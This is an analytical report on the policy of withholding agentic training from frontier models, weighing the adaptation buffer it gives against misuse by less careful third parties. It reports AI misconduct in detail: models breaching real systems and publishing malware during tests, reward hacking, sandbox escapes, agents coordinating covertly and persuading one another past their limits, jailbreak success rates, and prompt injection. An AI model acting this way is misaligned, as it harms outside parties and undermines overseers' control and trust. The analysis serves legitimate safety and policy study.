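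Toner's examples of how to use the buffer include helping power and water companies rework their security, building defensive tools with the best available models, and planning for recovery after a large attack. Governments could also guard against biological threats by screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) makes a similar case and sorts such measures into those that avoid harmful uses, defend against them or repair the damage. Toner favours modest delays that lengthen the buffer, including the present practice of keeping new frontier models private until open equivalents appear months or years later.

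During the buffer, fewer people also have access to the ability, and only through developers that can watch for misuse. Cost will not keep others out once open-weight models catch up. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Some people still can't run the biggest open models because they lack large computers, but that won't exclude them for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

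If a developer withholds agentic training from each new model, the public stays several months behind instead of being delayed once. This lag matters more when progress is fast. Suppose, for illustration, that the length of task agents can complete doubles every four months. An agent six months behind can then complete tasks about a third as long as the best agent can. If the length doubles every two months, the fraction is an eighth. Defenders would then have a larger jump to prepare for, but still only six months to do it.

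It is unclear how much defenders can do in that time. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI called that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

Events in October 2026 gave each of them some support. Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, including one in the web programming language PHP. His best guess was that the wave had brought more people and money into fixing software, and he took reports of overworked incident responders as a sign that the system was working. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that researchers found the PHP flaws with OpenAI and Google models. Defenders were using the best closed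 models to find flaws before attackers did, much as Toner recommends. If those companies had withheld agentic training, the defenders would have had weaker tools.

Finding a flaw early doesn't help if the repair reaches users late. Mozilla publishes some Firefox fixes before it sends users the update that contains them, so an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix before users receive it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 did this for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, producing working attacks that needed only one click from the victim. A few months' warning is enough time for Mozilla to change how it publishes fixes, but not for a hospital to replace old equipment.

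Toner also says her strategy could fail if progress is so fast that several threats arrive at once, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes public models much better at hacking. The second possibility is a particular problem for a developer that releases open weights without agentic training, because the powerful model is already public and the buffer ends whenever somebody trains it well. Defenders can't predict when that will happen, and they may have no working agent to help them find out what they will face. Toner's argument is about misuse by people, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

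### When the delay only changes the supplier

An adaptation buffer for a given ability ends when attackers can first get that ability from any source. If a developer withholds agentic training while equally capable rivals sell trained agents, that date doesn't change and defenders gain no time. The developer's former customers use other companies' agents instead, and if those are less safe, withholding has made things worse.

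Joint withholding by the closed developers can delay long-task abilities by five to eight months, but only those that older open-weight agents don't yet have. Less capable agents can still delete the wrong files or obey instructions hidden in a web page, so people who switch to an older agent face those risks from the first day. The argument for delay is therefore much stronger for rare attacks that need a very capable agent than for everyday accidents.

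Even a real delay may be too short. Suppose 80% of use eventually moves to agents that are four times as harmful, and a tenth of users would have retrained the careful agent anyway. By the break-even condition, withholding reduces harm over a year only if the move takes more than about seven months. Seven months is near the top of the range of lags for open-weight agents and far longer than any lag between the leading closed companies.

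A developer acting alone can achieve more when it is about to publish the weights of a model as good as the closed frontier. Malicious users who can't get what they want from closed services would otherwise have only open-weight agents that are five to eight months behind, and a fully trained release would close that gap immediately. Leaving out the agentic training prevents this until someone else adds it. Cursor and Prime Intellect took two to four months to do only part of that training, so doing all of it on a frontier model might take longer. Still, the delay is more realistically a few months than the full five to eight, and it ends for everyone once any company that has added the training publishes the resulting weights.

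## Are the third parties less careful?

Withholding agentic training backfires only if the agents people use instead are more harmful than the one they would otherwise have used. People who argue against withholding usually assume this. Nobody has measured how much harm different companies' agents do per task, so the evidence is indirect: what builders publish about safety, what they describe doing during training, and how their models respond to dangerous requests. This evidence supports the assumption much better for deliberate misuse than for everyday accidents.

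### Companies that deploy agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, examines 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, screened from 95 candidates found using language models. To qualify, an agent had to make at least three tool calls on its own, be able to change files or other things around it, and handle loosely described tasks. The product or its developer also had to be prominent, for example through a valuation of at least $1 billion, and the public had to be able to use the agent without programming. Agents for a single field, such as GitHub Copilot, did not qualify, and Cursor's agent is not on the list.

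Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields of information about each agent. Each person handled the same fields for every agent, to keep the standard consistent, and a second person checked every entry. Eight of the fields concern safety, including guardrails, sandboxing and outside testing. Across the 30 agents, the team found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. The missing share was 44% for chat products, 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 66% for tools that businesses use to automate office work.

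| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Has its own system card | 4 |
| Developer reports capability benchmarks | 9 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |

According to AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, developers disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with what the researchers call frontier levels of autonomy: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The same four have their own system cards, although a case study in the paper counts only two. All four come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which made ten of the 30 agents, and none of the 20 agents from other developers had a card.

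Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, is an example from the other 20. Once a user enters a request, Comet gives them little opportunity to step in as it works. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside testing of Comet. In 2025 security researchers showed that a malicious web page could plant commands that Comet would carry out, and that a crafted web address could extract data from services the user had connected. Perplexity had published research on defending against such attacks, but no results for Comet.

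Companies that sell tools for building office agents tend to leave safety to the customer. Seven of the 13 such products offer guardrails that customers can set up, but their makers describe no sandbox. HubSpot's agents ask for approval by default, but customers can set them to start automatically and run without it. Some builders advertise conduct that others would restrict. Browser Use, for example, markets its agent's ability to get past systems that block bots. By contrast, ChatGPT Agent is the only one of the 30 that signs its web requests cryptographically, so that websites can identify it.

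These findings fit the premise, but they are about disclosure. Staufer and colleagues read documents and tried out demonstrations but ran no tests, so a company that tests thoroughly and publishes nothing looks the same as one that never tests. Companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded, and only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. Large laboratories also have more staff to write system cards, and more regulators and journalists asking for them. A card doesn't guarantee a safe product, since Claude Code and ChatGPT are among the eight agents with known security incidents or concerns.

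A less obvious limit matters more to the question of withholding agentic training. The researchers recorded only features of the agent, not of the underlying model. Yet nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Apart from the leading American laboratories, only the Chinese developers use their own models. An office agent that runs on Claude therefore gets no credit in the Index for Anthropic's safety training, even though that training helps it refuse harmful tasks and ignore planted instructions.

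The Index is thus mostly evidence about companies that deploy agents trained by others. These companies seem to add little safety work that outsiders can see, and perhaps they need less because their supplier has already done some. If the supplier stopped offering trained agents, they would lose that safety work too. But nothing in the Index suggests that HubSpot or Zapier would start training models. They would more likely buy from another laboratory, and the effect on safety would depend on how careful that laboratory was.

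### Companies that train agents

Cursor and Prime Intellect are closer to the third parties in the argument because both changed a model's parameters.

Cursor's report on Composer 2 is more than 20 pages long and describes training in detail, but it includes no test of whether the model refuses harmful tasks or resists hijacking. OpenAI's system cards for its own coding agents cover both, as well as the accidental destruction of users' data. Apart from programming skill, Cursor tested whether the model is pleasant and predictable to work with. Three evaluations cover whether it follows instructions and a user's standing rules, whether it leaves the code alone when the user has only asked a question, and how it handles interruptions. These tests overlap with safety, since editing files nobody asked it to touch is a common kind of accident for an agent.

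Cursor also watched for unwanted behaviour during training. At one point the model began writing long reasoning in code comments, and at another it stopped using any tool except the command line. The team added rewards to correct such behaviour. It also routed all internet traffic from the practice tasks through a service that restricted what the model could reach, to limit effects on the outside world. So Cursor took care over its training, but mainly to protect its customers' experience and its own and other people's computers. It did not report any work on what a malicious customer might do.

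A footnote to Cursor's results suggests why a company might neglect misuse. When Cursor ran OpenAI's models on Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's safety filters refused five tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3 Codex, and Cursor scored every refusal as a failure. This is a fair way to show customers how many tasks a model will finish, but it means that safeguards can only lower a model's score on such a test.

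Cursor had a more serious problem with the next version, Composer 2.5, in practice tasks that had the model rebuild deleted features. In one case the model found a leftover cache from a tool that checks Python code, worked out the cache's file format and read the deleted function's signature. In another it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a program, to reconstruct an outside company's programming interface. Both are reward hacking, because the model earned the reward by recovering the answer when the task was meant to teach it to write one. Cursor found both cases with monitoring tools that use AI agents, and wrote that the cases demonstrate "the increasing care necessary for large scale RL".

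This episode gives evidence to both sides of the dispute. Cursor was looking for cheating, had tools that could find it, and published an unflattering result it could have withheld. Few of the companies in the Agent Index disclosed as much about their agents' faults. But third-party agent training had produced the kind of behaviour that safety-oriented agent training is meant to remove. Cursor gives no figure for how often the cheating happened, and doesn't say whether the released model still looks for shortcuts in customers' code. Leading laboratories have the same trouble with their own models, so the cheating alone doesn't show that Cursor is less careful, and the missing measurements are a better reason for concern.

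Cursor could probably take more care with little extra effort. It corrects single mistakes by inserting a reminder, and this method would work as well for a forbidden action as for a wrong tool name. The company describes using it for coding style and communication. This suggests that Cursor differs more in its priorities than in its ability, and a large customer or a regulator could change those priorities.

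Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3 is the closest test of withholding, since the team started from a base model and had no safety training to inherit. Senghaas and colleagues list nine sources of fine-tuning data and describe none of them as safety data: mathematics, programming, science, two collections of tool use, general chat, instruction-following, software repair and a mixture drawn from their practice tasks. Their six benchmarks all measure capability, and they report no results on refusals, hijacking or misuse.

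The model may still refuse some requests, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers in its chat data and a model trained on another model's answers can also pick up its refusals. Prime Intellect doesn't report checking whether this happened. During training, the team did run the programs that the model wrote in software that isolates them from the host computer, in case they were faulty or hostile. This protects Prime Intellect's servers, but not people who later run the model elsewhere.

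Prime Intellect's omission matters more than Cursor's because Prime Intellect published INTELLECT-3's weights and can't take them back. Customers use Composer through Cursor's product, so Cursor can add filters or replace the model if something goes wrong. But INTELLECT-3 was a modest model with unfinished agent training, and people could already download others like it, so misusers had less to gain from it. The missing safety work would have mattered far more if the same team had started from a frontier base model and published the result after the same checks.

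These are only two companies, and both are unusually open. They were available to study because they published long technical reports, which the least careful builders are unlikely to do. People who retrain a model to commit fraud are less careful by definition, and they don't write reports at all.

### What customers get from a rival laboratory

Most people who lose access to a careful developer's agent would switch to one that another lab trained. The best-studied alternative is Z.ai's open-weight GLM series. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested that model against misuse and hijacking.

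| Test | Design | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious hacking requests in chat | 30 requests, with and without a jailbreak | Refused most |
| Building working exploits with tools | 10 tasks of up to 300 turns | Refused none |
| Sensitive biology questions | Private set, with and without a jailbreak | Answered more than US models did, but fewer than other Chinese models did |
| Hijacking with public attacks | 31 attacks, planted in emails, calendar entries and documents | Never hijacked |
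| Hijacking with tailored attacks | An automated search for attacks that work on each model | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed US models |

For each model, CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the hacking requests, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

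The model refused chat requests that explicitly asked for help with an attack, but it never refused an agent task in which it had tools and a flaw to exploit. Other researchers have found the same gap between chat and tool use in many models. The two sets of requests are not fully comparable, though, because only the chat requests stated a malicious purpose. Security staff also build exploits to find out whether a flaw is dangerous, so refusing every such task would be a fault too.

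CAISI also tested the models as the public would get them. The American models ran with their developers' extra filters, while GLM-5.2 ran on CAISI's own servers without added filters, as it would for anyone who downloads it. This is the right comparison for someone choosing between the two, but it doesn't measure the quality of Z.ai's training alone, and Z.ai's own hosted service may block more. Z.ai published no results on refusals or hijacking. CAISI is part of the US government and was judging a Chinese company, but it reported the good hijacking results alongside the bad ones.

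According to The Next Web, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking or in biology that could serve both research and weapons. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark with it. GLM-5.2 did refuse some of CAISI's chat requests, so the difference probably lies in how openly the tasks stated their purpose. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a company that hosts its model can fix a jailbreak for all users, while the developer of an open-weight model can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

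Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 without a public safety framework, and it didn't reply when TechCrunch asked about SaferAI's findings, but it did respond by changing how it released the next model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, giving only selected security partners access in the meantime. Z.ai publicly defended itself by arguing that a world full of open software needs an "open shield". The company said GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. It also admitted that it could not control what people did with the weights after release.

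*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) describes three safeguards: a system to screen risky requests, another to monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Anyone who downloads the weights gets only the training. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, said that as far as they knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying an open release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says the safeguards were temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

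Tests after the release suggest that the two weeks achieved little. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had a commercial reason to publish the comparison. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports a similar finding from Irregular, a security firm with no competing model. Irregular asked the model to carry out 13 simulated attacks on computer networks. The model refused none and completed three, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

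Irregular also explicitly forbade GLM-5.3 to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and used that code to reach correct answers. In a separate test without that rule, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked models to find them. A model that remembers the original code can spot the flaw by comparison, and memory contributed to about 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 runs that Irregular examined. Closed models draw on remembered code too, but Pogorelec reports the broken prohibition only for GLM-5.3 and gives no rate for any other model, so it is unclear whether a careful developer's agent would have done better.

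In the break-even condition, h_t / h_c, the harm from others' agents relative to the careful actor's, therefore depends heavily on the type of harm. Someone who wants to attack a company gets far more help from GLM-5.3 than from a safeguarded closed model, and a ratio of four or even ten seems plausible for that use. For an office worker whose agent reads a poisoned email, GLM-5.2 is much closer to the American models in CAISI's results, and the ratio may not be far above one. The ratio for reckless rule-breaking is somewhere in between, but there is no good comparison to settle it. An argument against withholding that relies on rivals' carelessness is therefore strongest where their agents are also capable enough to do serious damage.

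### What the law requires of someone who retrains a model

Legal duties could make third parties more careful, but most such duties currently fall on whoever trained the original model.

In the European Union, the AI Act places the heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. These providers must assess and reduce risks that, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), range from major accidents to loss of control and help with weapons. A company that modifies such a model can become a provider too. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's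 computing, it uses a third of the 10^25 threshold instead. A company that stays below the limit has no duties as a model provider, though other parts of the Act may apply to the product it builds.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and RL, but only computing that the developer itself has used or plans to use, so a company that adds a little training to someone else's frontier model appears to fall outside the law. Covered developers must report serious safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold.

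Prime Intellect's project gives an idea of where these thresholds lie. It used at most about 737,000 chip-hours. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is about 40% of its maximum, the total was

737,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 operations

At the same efficiency and rental price, the thresholds correspond to the following costs.

| | Operations | Approximate rental cost |
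|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-3, at most | 1.1 × 10^24 | $1.8–2.2 million |
| EU line for modifying a systemic-risk model, if the original computing is unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | $5.7–6.9 million |
| California's line | 10^26 | $170–210 million |

Prime Intellect may have used more than a third of the computing that went into training its starting model, because that model was fairly small. But if a model is below the systemic-risk threshold, its provider's duties mostly concern documentation and copyright, and the provider doesn't have to test for misuse. Cursor is more likely to meet the European test, because it did a lot of extra pretraining on a much larger model. Almost no one would meet California's threshold without building their own frontier model.

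Legal thresholds of this kind are based on the size of a training run, which is a poor measure of how much the training changes a model's behaviour. Ai2 turned an open-weight model into a competent coding agent for less than $3,000 in computing, and removing a model's refusals can cost even less. The cheapest ways to make an agent are open to the most people and fall furthest below every legal threshold.

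The revenue threshold leaves a similar gap. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million. That revenue had doubled every year since 2022, but another doubling would still leave it well under $500 million. Z.ai, which probably had the world's most capable open-weight model, would therefore not have to publish a safety framework under California or New York law, even if its models were large enough to qualify and those states could enforce the requirement against a company in Beijing. According to The Next Web, Graham Webster of Stanford told reporters that China's own rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse. In August, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

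Some countries spread the duty more widely. South Korea's Framework Act requires risk management from "AI business operators", which include companies that deploy a model as well as those that develop it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found at least one provision on risk assessment in 16 of the 20 jurisdictions it surveyed, and 18 provisions that reach companies further down the chain, five of which apply only to those companies. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak rule can backfire when it applies only to companies further down the chain.

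Where no special rule applies, a third party still faces ordinary law. A company whose agent wipes a customer's files can be sued, and someone who uses an agent for fraud can go to prison. The law therefore gives Cursor a good reason to prevent accidents that hurt its customers, but less reason to prevent harm to strangers who may never learn which agent was involved. It gives an anonymous person who posts retrained weights online almost no reason to prevent harm.

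## Does a careful developer's agent training make safer agents, and does it last?

The argument that withholding shifts agent-building to less careful actors depends on the assumption that the careful developer would have made a safer agent. Anthropic, the sort of developer meant here, disclosed in July 2026 that its models had attacked real organisations' systems during security tests. It investigated and found that safety-oriented agent training makes a measurable difference, and that it had left some of this training out of the model that behaved worst.

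### One model, trained two ways

That model, Claude Mythos 5, was working on a hacking exercise from an outside company. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the exercise to the real internet. Mythos 5 published malicious software in the main public repository for Python packages. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was inside a simulation.

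Anthropic at first took that reasoning at face value. In September it withdrew that interpretation and described the problem as biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in whatever way lets it continue. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs without the preceding events, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Making the situation look more real hardly changed the model's behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous.

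Anthropic had already built some practice tasks that might have helped. In one kind, Anthropic makes an ordinary task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure and leaves the obstacle alone. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early tasks like these and another without them. There was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released the version without the tasks, and now calls leaving them out a mistake.

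After the incident, Anthropic resumed training from a copy of the model saved midway through its RL, using a larger set of safety tasks. It then tested the saved copy, the new version and the released model in 12 simulated scenarios designed to bring out biased reasoning. Another AI model scored the results from 1 (best) to 10.

| Version | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Saved copy, midway through RL | 5.2 | 6 |
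| Mythos 5, as released | 4.1 | 4 |
| Same saved copy, trained with more safety tasks | 2.8 | 2 |

Training with the larger set of safety tasks lowered the mean by 2.4 points, while the released model's training lowered it by 1.1. This comparison is unusually good evidence because both final versions started from the same partly trained model. However, Anthropic had also trained the released version to ask fewer unnecessary questions, so the safety tasks may not be the only difference. The scores also measure how a model reasons in a simulation, which is quite different from how much harm it does.

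A later model, Claude Opus 5, also improved during RL, with its mean score on the same kind of test falling from about 4.4 early on to 1.7 near the end. Anthropic was not yet tracking biased reasoning when it trained Opus 5, so it can't have tuned the model to this test. Agentic training therefore doesn't have to make a model more reckless. Anthropic suspects, but has not confirmed, that the improvement came from better practice tasks, including more safety tasks.

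Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, then gave it a simulated exercise that it could complete only by attacking an unrelated company. The variant attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models they tested did. The cheating that Cursor found in Composer 2.5 suggests that a third party with badly built practice tasks could teach an agent similar habits by accident. The effect would probably be weaker than that of training designed to encourage cheating.

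*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models as coding agents and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging research, although two of them often refused the work. Without a comparison to versions of the same models that lacked safety training, we can't tell whether that training explains the absence of confirmed sabotage.

### Newer models in simulated attacks

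Anthropic also tested whether successive models would repeat the behaviour seen in the incidents. In one simulated test, each model received a hacking exercise that it could solve only by going outside the permitted area. Anthropic counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system. In another simulated test, the model was given an ordinary software task that required it to go outside its sandbox.

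| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises the large improvement since Mythos 5 in both tests, but Mythos 5 was an outlier. In the hacking exercise, its two successors acted harmfully more often than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had. The sandbox test gives better evidence of progress, because the rate fell from about half to almost nothing over several models. These models differ in ability and in much of their training, so neither test isolates the effect of safety tasks. Anthropic also warns that its automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour, which probably makes the rates higher than in normal use.

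Another difficulty is that whenever Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully in the hacking exercise, it had first written, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated.

When a model recognises a test, these rates may overstate the danger because the model treats the test as a game in which nobody gets hurt, or understate it because the model behaves better than it would outside the test. The before-and-after numbers are therefore weaker evidence about real use than they look.

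New models also don't always improve on their predecessors. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that victims install) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced more alignment training after a serious failure of its own.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The failure began with a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a known flaw in a program and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI ran it on several models in July 2026, including an internal research model that it never meant to release. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those 198 were probably impossible.

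OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had set up an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, concluded that the main motive was to learn how the automated scorer worked.

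The agents had found a way to produce the answers within hours without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they got each answer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents' attack on another company gained them no points.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of this to training. During RL, one agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the part of the system that held the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no way to set one. The agent took control of the computer it was running on, changed the time and earned the reward. Such probing became more common over a training run that contributed to the research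 model.

OpenAI adds in its technical report that it had trained this model for persistence and for collaboration with other agents. Both are useful in long projects, but on an impossible task, persistence led the agents to increasingly risky methods. OpenAI thinks the agents' habit of improvising message boards grew out of legitimate training in teamwork. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping, which is similar to the practice tasks that Anthropic had left out of Mythos 5.

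Some agents did hold back. One called the activity on the board "clearly unethical" and declined to join. Another objected to running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then ran it after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. The safety training had evidently taught the agents some limits, but a message from an unfamiliar agent could override them.

Advocates of withholding can point out that agentic training produced most of what led to the incident: the persistence, the teamwork and the habit of looking for ways around the task. A model without that training would have been much less likely to keep working on an impossible problem for days. The incident also undermines confidence in careful developers. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In late June, on-call staff investigated another alert and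 advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI missed the pattern even though it had more staff and better monitoring tools than almost any third party.

Opponents reply that third parties would use the same kind of RL with less supervision. This is plausible because a company trying to match the leading agents will also have to train for persistence on practice tasks, some of which will be broken. But OpenAI is the only source for the explanation of what went wrong in training. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices and studied about 1,300 transcripts, largely with the help of AI agents that they say were often unreliable. Their investigation did not cover the training runs.

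### Other models that reached real systems

Anthropic found three more cases besides Mythos 5. Claude Opus 4.7 confused the fictional company in its exercise with a real company with nearly the same name. It wrote that the company was real but assumed the exercise covered it. When Anthropic replayed the decisive moments, the model engaged with the real site about 69% of the time. Adding proof that the business was real left the rate almost unchanged, at 67%. A notice on the site forbidding access lowered it to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator lowered it to zero. Opus 4.7 therefore respected stated prohibitions but didn't check for them itself.

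An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally broke the machine it was supposed to attack, which made its exercise impossible. It tried to give up, but the command for doing so didn't work. By the time it had tried seven more times, it had also broken into a third party's system. The model had the disposition that safety training aims for, but the scaffold gave it no working way to stop. In the remaining case, an internal research model tried to enter outsiders' systems and stopped when it realised that they were real, but it carried on in most replays from earlier in that run.

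AISI's *Incident Report* describes a separate case from late July. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the accompanying technical paper, which reports 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 runs of two hacking challenges. Some targeted real people. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm. The most serious case again involved Mythos 5. Other companies had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

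Such events seem to be rare. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, including some from training and from many tests unrelated to hacking, and found no further case as serious as the four already known. The events are therefore weak evidence against the careful developer when it comes to everyday accidents. They matter more for rare disasters. If neither careful nor careless developers can prevent those, the same risk belongs on both sides of the break-even comparison, which makes withholding look better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

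### How much of the safety is in the model?

All these tests ran without protections that customers normally get. OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals of hacking requests to measure their full ability, and AISI had disabled some safety filters and allowed internet access. Developers can fairly say that their products are safer than these incidents suggest. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, its product's normal instructions and scaffold could cut the tendency to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the filters it supplies with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three cases it studied in depth.

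These results also show how much of a careful developer's safety depends on safeguards outside the model's weights, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model goes without. A developer deciding whether to publish a trained agent's weights can judge the risk better from the July tests than from its products' record.

Even a company with good intentions may choose a less safe scaffold, replacing the developer's cautious instructions with shorter ones because they seem to get more work done. OpenAI found its hundredfold difference by comparing its product with the sort of light, generic instructions its researchers use. A third party that used similar instructions could lose most of that benefit without retraining the model.

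### What happens when others retrain the model

Retraining can weaken the safety that is in a model's parameters, even unintentionally. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) studied five models that their developers had already trained to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned three small open models on harmless examples of web browsing and, separately, of coding, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on coding only. They gave each model harmless and harmful tasks before and after fine-tuning.

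| Model and kind of task | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, coding | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, coding | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

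Every model completed more harmful tasks after training, but for different reasons. Qwen completed four times as many harmful web tasks even though it refused more of them. Before training, it had refused almost none and had probably failed at most of them because it lacked the skill, since it also failed at 97% of the harmless ones. Its change was more a gain in competence than a loss of safety. Llama and Gemini did become less safe, since their refusals fell steeply. On coding tasks, refusals by Llama and GLM also dropped, from about 15% and 14% to under 3%.

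Hahm and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on successful work has this effect because it teaches the model to begin with an action, which makes it less likely to produce the stock phrases that usually start a refusal. In the web test, all of Llama's refusals began with "I cannot".

The proposed remedy, PING, adds a short text to the start of the agent's reply to steer it towards refusing harmful requests. Inserting "I can't" made Llama refuse every harmful web task, but it also cut its success on harmless ones from 22.4% to 10.3%. PING therefore searches for better wording. A language model proposes five openings in each of 20 rounds, software scores each one for both refusals and useful work, and the best ones guide the next round. The winning text raised refusals by an average of 68.3% for web agents and 44.6% for coding agents, and reduced performance by 1.8%. A third party could easily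 adopt PING, but it is an addition to the scaffold, so anyone who runs the model can leave it out.

Reinforcement learning can do subtler damage. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer factual questions by searching, and rewarded them for giving the right final answer in the right format. The trained models still refused over 90% of harmful requests, about as often as before. They usually turned the request into a harmless search. For example, a model asked how to launder money would look up the legal consequences.

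That protection depended on the models refusing before they searched. When the researchers used a short prompt to make them search first, the RL-trained models sent a series of harmful queries, each seeking another part of the answer. A separate model scored these queries up to 68.6% lower on safety than queries from the same models before RL, a drop that an ordinary refusal test would have missed.

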